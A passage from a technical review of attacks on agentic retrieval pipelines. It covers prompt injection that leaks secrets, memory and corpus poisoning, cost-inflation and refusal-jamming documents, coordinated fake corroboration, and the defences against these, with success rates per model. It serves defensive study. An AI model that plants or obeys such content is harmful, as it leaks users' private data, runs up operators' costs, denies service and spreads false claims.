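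They ran 1,068 versions of the attack on each model, made from 89 templates with 12 variants each. A trial counted as a success if the secret reached the server.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |

Model size did not predict safety, since the larger Qwen3 model leaked more than the smaller one, while the larger Hermes 4 model leaked less. Rall and colleagues attribute most of the variation to safeguards, especially OpenAI's practice of training models to give instructions from tools less authority than those from operators and users. Even GPT-4.1 nano's low rate of 1.2% means that about 13 versions of the attack worked, and an attacker needs only one. The researchers ran each version once, so some that failed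 might succeed if repeated.

The setup favoured the attacker in other ways. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would have to get the page into the search results, and they added no defences beyond the model's own. The models also date from 2025. But a refusal may depend on how the request is worded. Rahman and Kim (2026) found in *The Framing Gap* that GPT-4o refused every blunt request to leak a secret but could comply fully when the same request looked like routine configuration. The reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time when the model's instructions included a confidentiality policy and 38.1% when they did not, a difference within the margin of error.

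The type of tool also affects where a secret can leak. Rall and colleagues' agent could open any web address, so the secret went straight to the attacker. A tool that only sends search terms to a fixed provider would send the secret to that provider, and the attacker would also need a way to see the queries. In the supplier pipeline, removing the ability to open arbitrary pages would close the direct route, but it would also limit the planner to the text the search service returns about Cedar's breach.

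### What a cache must check

Some private text reaches the wrong person through F9, after retrieval has finished. If the cache stores answers by the question's wording alone, the trainee who asks about supplier breaches an hour after the authorised employee will receive the same answer, including the contract date. The pipeline does not search for the second request, so the permission filter never runs.

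In a service with several corporate customers, the same mistake can expose one company's data to another. Employees of any company might ask "Which of our suppliers has had a breach?", and the correct answer is different for each company. A cache that also matches questions with similar embeddings increases the risk, because two people no longer need to use the same words to get the same cached answer.

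The operator can make the cache stricter in several ways, and each gives up some of the savings.

| Condition for reusing an answer | Who could receive the answer about Cedar | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | Any customer's employees | None |
| Same question and company | Everyone at the firm, including the trainee | No reuse between companies |
| Same question and user | Only the original employee | Little reuse |
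| Same question and access rights | Colleagues with identical rights | The cache must track changes in those rights |
| Same question, and the user may read every source | Anyone entitled to the contracts and wiki notes | A permission check on each source every time |

The last rule fits the purpose best, because an answer is only as private as its source documents. It requires the cache to store a list of sources with each answer. Azure can return such a list, including the sensitivity label of any document that has one.

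A cache that keeps answers for a day without rechecking permissions could extend the two-minute delay in Amazon's service to a day. An employee who changed departments in the morning could still receive cached answers in the afternoon based on documents they can no longer retrieve from the contracts index.

Caching the results of sub-queries may be riskier than caching final answers. Users phrase their questions in many ways, but a planner tends to reduce them to a few standard searches, such as "backup-storage contracts". Because these searches recur more often than the original questions, a cache without permission checks would expose restricted passages more often. Logs also need protection, since Azure's optional activity record includes the sub-queries, which can contain private details such as the contract date.

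### Memory that outlasts its sources

An assistant with long-term memory stores facts or summaries from one session and retrieves them in later ones. After the supplier question, it might save the note "Cedar's contract began in January 2025, and it had a breach in May". This note has no access list unless the system gives it one. If the assistant saves it to a memory shared by the whole team, the trainee can read the contract date without searching the contracts index.

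A summary of several documents should be open only to people who may read all of them. Azure partly supports this by giving each response a single sensitivity label, typically the most restrictive among its sources. But the label doesn't indicate whether the sources are reliable. A note based on a confidential contract and a stranger's web page would be labeled "Confidential", which might make the stranger's claim look more official.

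Memory is an attractive target for poisoning because saved notes can lose their origin. Suppose an attacker changes the date of Cedar's breach in the trade-press report to November 2024, and the publisher corrects it two days later. If someone at the firm asks about suppliers once a week, the false page can affect at most one answer. But if the assistant saves the conclusion "Cedar has had no breach during its contract", the error can affect a dozen more answers over the next three months. The planner may not search the web again, because the note looks like an established finding of the firm's own.

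An attacker can also target the agent's memory. Xu and colleagues count this memory, along with documents and databases, as part of the knowledge that a retrieval system must protect. They list three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in memory to influence an agent's later retrieval, planning or actions. Such a record can meet the retrieval condition from PoisonedRAG long after the session in which it was planted, without the attacker present.

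Research on defences has not kept up with attacks that persist in this way. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 of 64 attack papers cover a broad range of future questions or unknown records, but only two of 56 defence papers do. Only four of the defence papers focus mainly on the stored knowledge, by checking its integrity, tracking its origin or repairing it after an attack.

Memory is especially hard to repair. When the trade journal corrects its report, an operator can refresh the copy in the search index. But the saved note about Cedar may not mention the journal, and the assistant may have used that note to write others, such as a recommendation to renew the contract. Without a record of which sources led to which notes, the operator would have to read the whole memory or erase it.

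## Stopping rules, cost and denial of service

Retrieved text can harm an operator even when every answer stays correct, by making the pipeline search or reason for longer than the question needs. Other planted texts stop the pipeline from answering at all. Both are attacks on availability, and the first kind depends on what ends the search.

### How a pipeline decides to stop

| Stopping rule | What ends the search | Can retrieved text influence it? |
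|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence | The planner judges that it can answer | Yes, because the planner reads the passages |
| Passing grade | The grader's score exceeds the router's threshold | Yes, because the grader computes the score from the passages |
| Round limit | A counter reaches a fixed number | No |
| Budget | Tokens, money or time run out | No, but the text can use the budget up faster |

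Most systems use both a judgement and a limit to determine when to stop searching. According to *Stop-RAG* (2025), some designs prompt the model to state whether to continue, while others train it to decide, as Self-RAG does with its reflection tokens.

Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, writes the judgement as a threshold. If $s_t$ is a judge's score for the evidence gathered by round $t$, and $\theta$ is the threshold, the search stops at

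$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \ge \theta\}$$

The search stops the first time the score crosses $\theta$, so a passage that pushes the score over $\theta$ too early ends the search before better evidence arrives. A passage that holds the score down prolongs the search. In the supplier example, a false page that clears Cedar could end the search early, while a vague rumour of a second breach, which no source confirms or denies, could prolong it.

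Systems misjudge when to stop searching even when nobody is attacking. Luo studied Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, on 200 HotpotQA questions. Of its 523 searches, 143 (27%) came when the system could already have given the right answer, and on ten questions it had the right answer available but finished with a wrong one. Luo then trained a small judge to stop the search sooner. On 800 further questions, the judge saved 3.7% of the searches and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Of its 69 early stops, 27 came when the system did not yet have the right answer.

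### What a loop costs

If a planner issues $s$ sub-queries in each of $r$ rounds and each search returns $k$ passages, the pipeline makes $s \times r$ searches and $s \times r \times k$ grading calls. With four sub-queries, three rounds and ten passages, it makes 12 searches and 120 grading calls, compared with one search and no grading calls in a fixed pipeline.

If a fraction $p$ of the searches fail, and each failure triggers a fallback that also returns $k$ pages to grade, both totals grow by a factor of $1 + p$.

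| Share of searches that fail | Searches | Gradings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 120 |
| 45.6%, the share of PopQA questions that CRAG would send to the web | about 17 | about 175 |
| All | 24 | 240 |

Reading costs grow faster than searching costs, because the planner rereads the history before each new round. If the grader accepts everything, the planner reads no passages before the first round, $sk$ before the second and $2sk$ before the third, and the answering model finally reads $3sk$. Over $r$ rounds the total is

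$$sk \cdot \frac{r(r+1)}{2}$$

which comes to 240 passage readings in the example, without any fallbacks. Doubling the rounds to six doubles the searches and gradings but multiplies the readings by 3.5, to 840.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding these costs together by counting a generated token as 1, an input token as 0.25 and a search as 500, based on typical commercial prices. If a passage has about 130 tokens, the 12 searches cost 6,000 units and the 240 readings cost 7,800. A fixed pipeline that searches once and reads ten passages costs 825. The loop is about 17 times as expensive, before counting the gradings or anything the models write.

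The operator normally sets $k$, but the planner often chooses $s$ and decides whether to run another round. The planner reads retrieved text before making those choices, so a page written by an outsider can influence two of the three factors. The formula also omits the time a model spends reasoning about what it has read, which an attacker can increase without causing any extra searches.

### Longer reasoning in one call

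A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it may go back over them many times when its evidence conflicts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CODE* by planting one self-contradictory passage for each of 200 numerical questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue. Each pipeline searched once, and the retriever always returned the planted passage. The HotpotQA results follow.

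| Model | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Increase | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.8 times | 50% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9 times | 57% | 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7 times | 54% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4 times | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.5 times | 72% | 81% |

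On MuSiQue the increases ranged from 5.3 to 21.6 times. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the attack is hard to notice because accuracy does not fall. Accuracy actually rose for every model, probably because each planted passage includes the correct number among the conflicting ones. The attack is therefore hard to notice only if the attacker knows the right answer and is willing to include it.

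*Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) presents CREEP, a similar attack that uses a language model trained to write documents that make other models generate more text. They tested it on pipelines that search once and read five passages. On Natural Questions, the strongest version multiplied GPT-5's output length by 13.1, but Qwen-turbo's by only 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.2 and DeepSeek-R1's by 1.9. These averages include the questions for which the retriever missed the planted document.

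DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about 21 times as long in one study and produced about twice as much text in the other. The attackers' access probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each passage using feedback from the model they were attacking, while CREEP's documents had to work on models not used in its training. The studies also used different questions, and numerical ones may give a model more to recheck.

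The detailed results for CREEP are less favourable to the attacker than the abstract's claim that the attack does not degrade answers. When the retriever returned the planted document, GPT-5's answer matched the correct one in about 75% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 51%. Three quarters of GPT-5's responses showed visible signs of manipulation, so users might well notice that something was wrong.

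### More rounds of search

Both attacks used a single search, so neither shows that a planted document can make a planner search again. In a loop, an expensive passage might also raise the cost of every later call that reads the history, but these experiments did not test that either.

A study by Xie and colleagues offers indirect evidence, although it involved no attacker. They let six models make up to ten searches per question and compared several document collections. Replacing a current copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages raised the average cost per correct response 3.6 times, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. They attribute the increase to extra searching, but their cost measure also includes input tokens, so longer documents may account for some of it. An attacker would also need far more than one page to make a whole collection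 noisy.

The tampered retriever that Xu, Hua and Xiao studied can prolong the search more directly.

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested attacks meant to run up the operator's bill, which security engineers call denial of wallet. It is the only availability study among the 34 in the review discussed earlier. They ran eight agent designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, using 91 HotpotQA questions turned into long conversations. Denial of wallet succeeded most often, 62% of the time on average, compared with 47% for retrieval poisoning and under 20% for prompt injection. Looser settings, such as allowing more retries, raised its success rate from 58% to 81%, and turning retries off lowered it.

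This ranking deserves some caution because it reflects how often an agent broke a rule, such as exceeding its tool budget, not how much money the operator lost. The average also conflicts with the paper's table of exposed designs, which marks only three of the eight as failing in at least 30% of runs. Even if those three always failed and the other five failed just under 30% of the time, the average would be about 56%. The finding about looser settings is easier to accept, since an agent with a larger allowance can spend more.

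### Making the system refuse

An attacker can also deny service with little effort by making the system refuse to answer, which is called jamming. In *Machine Against the RAG*, one planted document per question made six small open models refuse between 28% and 73% of the questions they had previously answered. A refusal gives the user nothing to fact-check, and models refuse often enough that one more looks normal. But documents tuned against one model seldom worked on another, which limited the threat to systems the attacker could query repeatedly.

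Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, removed that limitation with an attack that also plants one document per question but never queries the target system. They tested nine models on 200 questions from each of three collections. The table gives the share of previously answered questions that GPT-5.2 refused.

| Attack on GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
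|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| 2026 method | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| 2026 method, with an injection filter on new documents | 73.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

The filter did little on the first two collections because this is another case of data-only manipulation, and the documents contain no instructions. Re-ranking did not help either. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 75.9% to 89.8% of the time in pipelines with a re-ranker because the planted documents are relevant to the question. One re-ranker moved them up the list. Stronger safety training may make models more vulnerable. *Machine Against the RAG* reports that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam, and the newer attack works by triggering the model's tendency to avoid risky subjects.

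These pipelines also searched only once. In a loop, a refusal might lead the planner to search again and find an answer elsewhere, or it might lead to more rounds that all end in refusal. The second outcome would satisfy someone who wants to hide Cedar's breach, and it would also increase the operator's bill.

### Limits, budgets and alarms

Language-model agents also exceed their budgets outside the laboratory. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on denial of wallet, cites a catalogue of 63 such incidents.

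A limit needs to be in the software, not in the prompt. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a similar problem with abstention in an assistant that searches a research group's own papers. Two attempts to solve it through the prompt failed before a constraint in the code worked. Prompts also gave only partial protection against the CODE attack. With instructions to reason briefly, the number of reasoning tokens was still 2.1 to 14.6 times normal. Filtering out suspicious passages brought it to 4.0 to 8.4 times normal.

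An operator needs to limit both the number of searches and the number of tokens a model may generate per call. Qwen-Plus generated an average of 55,665 reasoning tokens after a single search, so a search cap alone would not have reduced its token use. A token cap per call does not limit the number of calls. With both limits and a maximum number of sub-queries per round, the operator can calculate the maximum cost of a question in advance.

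Per-user budgets work best against a malicious user, who can run up costs without planting a document. Xie and colleagues found that for most models the most expensive outcome was an attempt to answer an unanswerable question. Telling the models that they could decline lowered the average cost per correct response by about a quarter, but also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. A planted document uses up the budgets of innocent users. If many employees ask about suppliers and retrieve the same costly page, the budgets protect the firm's money but lock those employees out. The operator would do better to record which passages appear in unusually expensive runs, since a page that recurs in them can be removed for everyone.

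An alarm on unusual length could start that investigation. In the CODE experiment on HotpotQA, GPT-5.1 used more than five times its normal reasoning tokens on 84% of the attacked questions. But the researchers knew how many tokens each question took without the attack, while an operator has only an average over other questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 3,376 tokens on the attacked HotpotQA questions, only 3.5 times the 970 it normally needed for a harder MuSiQue question. An alarm set at five times the average would miss many of these cases, and most of CREEP's effect on three of its four models. A lower setting would stop more of the long, legitimate questions that agentic retrieval is meant to answer.

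The main objection to hard limits is that they prevent denial of service but can leave answers incomplete. Luo's experiment measured this loss on ordinary questions. With no searches, the system answered 18.5% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly. One search raised this to 34%, two to 43%, three to 46% and four to 47%. A cap of three therefore loses almost no accuracy on these questions, most of which need two facts, but it would cut short the supplier question, which took five searches. Xie and colleagues found that one model's accuracy kept improving until about seven searches.

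*AutoSearch* (2026) argues for varying search depth with the difficulty of the question and the ability of the model. This suits legitimate questions better than a fixed depth. But if the system judges difficulty from what it has retrieved, an attacker can plant a page that makes an easy question look hard, and so regain control over how much work the system does. Any adaptive rule therefore still needs a fixed maximum.

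An attacker can exploit the limit on search rounds. The long account of Alder's lawsuit did its damage by diverting the planner until it ran out of rounds. Without a limit, the planner might eventually have searched for Cedar, but it could also have kept searching indefinitely. The operator can reduce this risk by dividing the allowed searches among the parts of the question. If each supplier gets four searches, a distraction about Alder can use up only Alder's share. When a share runs out, the answer should name the supplier whose check is unfinished, so that the employee does not assume Cedar had no breach just because the answer doesn't mention it.

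## Whether repeated retrieval makes poisoning harder

A budget limits the number of searches, but there are good arguments both for and against the claim that the searches within it make an answer safer.

One side expects extra rounds of retrieval to dilute a planted page. If each search returns five passages and only the first search returns the planted page, that page is one of fifty passages after ten searches. The agent can also cross-check what it reads. If a page says Cedar's breach happened in November 2024, the agent can search for the date and find Cedar's own notice. Earlier results fit this view. In Dong and colleagues' tests, an unreliable page's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini fell from 90.5% with a single search to 57.4% with repeated searching, and attacks in which each planted document works alone mostly failed against agents that search repeatedly.

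The opposing argument is that each round of retrieval gives the system another chance to retrieve hostile text. If a fixed pipeline's only search misses a planted page, that page can't affect the answer, but an agent that keeps searching may still find it. The page can then influence the agent's later queries and spread the contamination to later rounds.

### From exposure to success

Let $p$ be the chance that one search returns at least one hostile passage. If the rounds are independent, the formula used earlier for fallbacks gives the chance that at least one of $n$ rounds does so:

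$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 5\%$, this is 14% after three rounds, 23% after five and 40% after ten. Ten rounds is a long session. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined 14.44 million searches that agents sent to a research service over six months and found that more than 90% of the sessions with several searches had at most ten steps.

The formula gives the chance that an agent reads a hostile passage, but the agent may not believe it. The attack's overall success rate is this chance multiplied by the share of exposed runs in which the agent is misled. Extra rounds raise the chance of exposure and, if cross-checking works, lower the share misled. Dong and colleagues' two figures can serve as rough values for that share, because their tests always put the bad page among the results.

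| Chance of a hostile passage per search | Attack success with one search | Attack success with ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| 20% | 18.1% | 51.2% |
| 60% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 100% | 90.5% | 57.4% |

On these assumptions, ten rounds of retrieval are worse than one unless a single search has at least a 63% chance of returning the hostile page. Repetition therefore helps mainly against attackers whose page the first search would probably return. Many experiments, including Dong and colleagues', place the page where the agent is bound to encounter it. These experiments test cross-checking fairly but don't measure how repeated searches increase the chance of encountering the page.

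Retrieval rounds in a real run are not independent. If each of ten rounds has a 5% chance of returning a hostile passage, the chance that a run retrieves at least one is between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if hostile passages appear in either every round or none, and 50% if they never appear in more than one round of the same run. Reworded queries often return pages the agent already has, which pushes the chance towards the lower end.

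Dependence between searches also matters after the agent retrieves its first hostile passage. If that passage changes the next query, it can raise the chance of retrieving another well above 5%. The tampered retriever that Xu and colleagues built is an extreme case because it can keep returning one chosen document however often the agent changes its queries.

### Thirteen attacks on seven designs

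*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest direct comparison. Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a false answer chosen by the attacker, three to make the system refuse chosen questions, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. Each attack had 100 target questions. The retriever returned five passages, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

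They ran all 13 attacks on a fixed pipeline and on six more advanced designs, using planted texts written for the fixed pipeline:

- AAR (sequential) also searches once and answers, but with a retriever trained to suit many different language models.
- SuRe (branching) drafts several candidate answers, summarises the evidence for each and picks the best supported.
- Adaptive-RAG (conditional) uses a classifier to decide whether a question needs retrieval at all.
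- IRCoT (loop) searches again, using its last response as the query, until a response contains an answer.
- FLARE (loop) answers from the model's own knowledge first and searches only if the model assigned that answer a low probability.
- RQ-RAG (loop) splits the question into sub-queries and resolves ambiguities.

The table shows simple averages of attack success over the seven false-answer attacks and over the three that try to make the system refuse chosen questions. The last two columns show these averages after the researchers added correct texts for each question to the collection.

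| Design | False answers, Natural Questions | Refusals, Natural Questions | False answers, 5 correct texts added | False answers, 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 78% | 77% | 18% | 7% |
| AAR | 83% | 83% | 32% | 16% |
| SuRe | 54% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 75% | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| IRCoT | 77% | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| FLARE | 7% | 3% | 2% | under 1% |
| RQ-RAG | 65% | 4% | 14% | 4% |

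Repeated retrieval alone gave almost no protection. On Natural Questions, IRCoT's result was within four points of the fixed pipeline's for all 13 attacks. For false answers, this is probably because IRCoT stops searching once it has an answer, and a planted passage supplies one before any cross-checking. A refusal contains no answer, so it should have triggered another search, but the refusal rate didn't fall either, perhaps because a refusal makes a poor search query.

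RQ-RAG resisted attacks meant to cause refusals much better than those meant to cause false answers. Splitting the question seems to have kept it answering, but it was right only 55% of the time under the three refusal attacks. Trigger attacks also worked much better against some designs than others. The most effective, AgentPoison, succeeded 99% of the time against the fixed pipeline and 100% against IRCoT, but 6% against RQ-RAG and 1% against FLARE. The other two were weak even against the fixed pipeline, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the similarity measure they used.

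FLARE was robust because it often skipped retrieval. Zhang and colleagues describe adaptive retrieval as a promising defence, but Adaptive-RAG also decides whether to search and was nearly as vulnerable as the fixed pipeline. A design gains this protection only if it answers most questions without searching the corpus, and it then loses some correct answers. With 30 correct texts per question in the collection, FLARE answered 76% of questions correctly under the false-answer attacks, while the fixed pipeline answered 89%. Skipping retrieval would also be useless for the supplier question, since no model's training data contains the firm's contracts.

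### Many correct documents

The largest reduction in the table comes from adding correct texts to the collection, not from changing the design. Adding five per question cut the average success rate of false-answer attacks on the fixed pipeline from 78% to 18%, and adding thirty cut it to 7%. In the original collection, most questions had only one correct text among the five retrieved, so little contradicted the planted texts. The added texts displaced planted ones from the top five and contradicted any that remained.

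This is good evidence for dilution, but the test conditions favored it. The researchers began each added text with the target question itself, which raised its ranking, and few real documents are written that way. Dilution also worked less well against an attack from the CorruptRAG family, designed to make each planted text persuasive on its own, than against the other attacks. That attack still succeeded 50% of the time with five correct texts added and 20% with thirty. On MS MARCO, a collection of web pages, the figures were 66% and 44%.

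Rewording the question gives some protection too. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues turned each target question into a five-turn conversation, and the system rewrote the latest question using the whole history before searching. The success of PoisonedRAG's texts fell from 62% to 44%, and that of texts with injected commands from 94% to 17%, partly because the retriever returned fewer of them. The refusal figures from this test are less reliable, because GPT-4.1 declined more than half of the questions in the three trigger attacks even though the retriever had returned none of the planted texts. Luo and colleagues advise against relying on rewriting as a defence, citing InceptionRAG, a 2026 attack whose documents the retriever reliably returns even after the question is rewritten.

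The models in the benchmark are old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the newest models in the side tests, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Claude resisted false answers much better than the others, and current models may do even better. But attackers can also use better models. When GPT-4.1 wrote the PoisonedRAG texts instead of GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate against the same pipeline rose from 62% to 84%.

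### The seven defences

Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on the fixed pipeline. The figures are again averages over the attacks on Natural Questions. Without an attack, the undefended pipeline correctly answered 82% of the questions used for the false-answer attacks.

| Defence | What it does | False answers | Correct answers, same attacks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78% | 14% | 77% |
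| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before searching | 79% | 12% | 80% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes texts that read unnaturally | 78% | 14% | 79% |
| Norm filter | Removes texts with unusually large embeddings | 78% | 14% | 78% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with the model's own knowledge | 52% | 40% | 3% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages support its answer | 50% | 45% | 2% |
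| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 27% | 43% | 25% |
| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages, removes suspicious groups, then adds the model's own knowledge | 4% | 71% | 1% |

TrustRAG looks far better than the others, but its filter often removed all five passages, even when every one was genuine. On a HotpotQA collection with thirty correct texts added per question, it removed between 94% and 100% of the genuine texts. The filter groups passages by similarity, and the added texts all began with the same question, so it may have treated them as a coordinated set. When no passages remain, the model answers from memory, as it does in FLARE, so TrustRAG is least useful for the questions that most need retrieval.

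RobustRAG does the opposite, keeping every passage but limiting the influence of each. It substantially reduced false answers but still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The test was hard for RobustRAG because most of the retrieved passages came from the attacker, and its guarantee assumes that such passages are a minority.

### Why a guarantee for one search does not cover a loop

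A simplified version shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose that ten passages each produce a separate answer to the supplier question, and the system chooses the most common. Eight produce "Cedar" and two produce "Birch". An attacker who replaces two passages can shift the count to six against four at most, so the system still answers "Cedar". In general, if $a$ passages support the leading answer and $b$ support the runner-up, the result survives $m$ replaced passages as long as

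$$a - b > 2m$$

RobustRAG ranks keywords from the separate answers instead of counting whole answers, but it also depends on limiting how many passages the attacker controls.

The argument assumes that the search results with and without an attack differ in at most $m$ passages. In a loop, this is true only of the first round. If a planted passage changes the planner's next query, every passage in the second round may be different. As with the staged documents described earlier, one hostile passage out of five can lead to a search where all five results are the attacker's. Even if the second round returns only genuine pages, they may be about Alder's lawsuit instead of Cedar's breach, and the original margin does not account for that change.

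A guarantee for one round of retrieval could extend to later rounds if the system also protected the next query, for example by deriving a query from each passage and choosing the most common one. If the planted passages could not change that choice, the next search would return what it would have returned anyway, apart from at most $m$ planted passages, and the same reasoning would apply to the following round. But the most common query would need a large enough lead in every round. If each round independently had a 90% chance of meeting this condition, every round would meet it in 73% of three-round searches but only 35% of ten-round searches.

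Multi-step questions also tend to have small margins. The start date of Cedar's contract appears in a single document, so a rule requiring several passages to agree would discard it. Queries are also free text, and those derived from different passages would seldom match closely enough to count as agreement. Extending RobustRAG's single-round guarantee to whole research sessions is an open problem, according to Luo and colleagues.

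### One planted result in every round

A single injected page often fails because the agent searches further and cross-checks. Breadcrumbing (2026), an attack that Luo and colleagues describe in their review, avoids this dilution by adding one entry the attacker controls to the results of every query and coordinating the entries across the whole search. The agent then finds more of the attacker's evidence each time it checks, and the attack succeeds much more often.

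Suppose each search returns five genuine results. After ten rounds, a single planted page would be one result in 51, or 2%. If the attacker has an entry in every round, they have 10 results in 60, the same one-sixth share as after the first search. Each round still has a clear honest majority, so the assumption behind a defence that examines rounds one at a time would hold. But the ten planted entries agree with each other, while the fifty genuine results may cover many different points.

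Luo and colleagues conclude that studies of looping agents should measure an attacker's strength by entries per round, not total entries. Breadcrumbing assumes the attacker already controls a result slot, whereas an ordinary publisher would have to get a page to rank for every query the planner writes.

### Pages that corroborate each other

Publishers can still make several pages support one another. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of three such pages in its tests: one that appears to come from an authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both. An agent that counts each page as a separate source finds three, although the review and the forum post both trace back to the first page.

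In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how ten recent models handle poisoned web evidence. They recount that in March 2026 a television investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it.

Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, has 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands, with five planted pages for each brand. The planted pages have three versions. The first asserts that the product is good, and the second puts the same claim inside a plausible guide or review. In the third, several pages back up the claim with ratings, certificates and user feedback. The agents answered 120 questions about products such as sunscreen and power banks, with up to ten rounds of searching and opening pages. The table gives the share of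 exposed runs in which the final answer endorsed an invented brand, even weakly. The second figure in each cell is for agents whose prompt warned them about unfamiliar brands and false corroboration.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Corroborating pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7%, 17.2% | 38.6%, 19.6% | 51.6%, 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 33.3%, 33.3% | 47.6%, 49.2% | 46.8%, 42.9% |
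| Kimi-K3 | 37.5%, 10.9% | 32.3%, 24.2% | 35.9%, 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6%, 25.0% | 45.2%, 24.6% | 31.7%, 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7%, 35.5% | 59.3%, 42.6% | 69.4%, 60.3% |

Across all ten models, the average without the warning rose from 43% for bare claims to 51% for corroborating pages, although Kimi-K3 and MiniMax-M3 did slightly better against corroboration. The agents' ability to identify the evidence as unreliable changed more sharply. On a grading model's scale of 0 to 2, their average score fell from 1.02 to 0.33. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap.

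To test whether repeated search helps, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B were given the same questions in two setups. In one, the agent searched and opened pages over several rounds. In the other, the system searched once, supplied the contents of the top-ranked pages and required an answer. Both models endorsed fewer invented brands in the agentic setup, with and without the warning. This was also true on questions where planted text had been read in both setups, so the benefit did not come only from missing the bad pages. But the agents were hardly better at recognising why the evidence was unreliable, and their answers were usually no more useful and sometimes less useful.

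This is the clearest support for the first view among recent models, but the agentic version also let the model choose which pages to open, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rounds. Switching on step-by-step reasoning alone also lowered the endorsement rate of the same two models by 9 to 20 points.

The study also examined whether agents correct themselves. The warning raised the share of exposed runs in which an agent obtained new, independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues conclude that verification rarely leads to recovery, and Luo and colleagues repeat this, but the detailed figures suggest that the problem is instead that agents rarely check claims they have accepted. In only 23 runs with the warning did an agent visibly accept a planted claim and then obtain independent evidence. The agent dropped the brand in 17 of those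 runs, so agents that checked usually corrected themselves, as far as 23 cases can show.

### When further searching helps

The invented brands may also explain why independent evidence was so scarce. Cross-checking works only if an honest source has covered the same point. No genuine page mentions a product that does not exist, so an agent looking for a second opinion finds mostly the attacker's pages.

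Suppose an attacker publishes a page denying Cedar's breach. Further searches should help, because Cedar's notice and the trade-press report both contradict the page. They help more if the planner searches for the breach without borrowing terms from the suspicious page and keeps searching after finding a first answer. An attacker who can place an entry in every set of results would remove much of this advantage.

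Now suppose the attacker invents a breach at Birch. Neither companies nor journalists publish reports that no breach happened, and the wiki's note from last spring cannot rule out a later breach. Each further search for "Birch breach" will therefore find either the false story, which a single search might have missed, or nothing relevant. If two or three sites repeat the story, they will look like confirmation.

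## Controls at each trust boundary

An operator can control whether a planted story about a breach at Birch triggers new searches and whether it causes private contracts to leave the firm, but no control can establish that the story is false.

### Asking a model and enforcing a rule

Some controls depend on a model's judgement. Gurung and colleagues added a warning to their planner's prompt that ends by asking it to "avoid leaking enterprise information". The warning almost stopped one model from leaking but had no effect on another. A classifier that looks for injected instructions also depends on judgement, but adds a second model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call such defences heuristic. Deceiving both models takes an attacker more effort than deceiving one, but it is still possible. An operator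 can measure how often the defence stops known attacks, but that rate doesn't carry over to an attacker who has studied the defence. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted to the leading defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

Other controls are ordinary code, which applies the same rule whatever a retrieved page contains.

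| Control | What it guarantees, if the operator configures it correctly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document permissions | The retriever returns nothing that the user may not read | Leaks of documents that the user may read |
| List of allowed destinations | Requests go nowhere else | The contents of a request, and where an allowed service forwards it |
| Limits on searches and tokens | A question has a known maximum cost | Unfinished answers |
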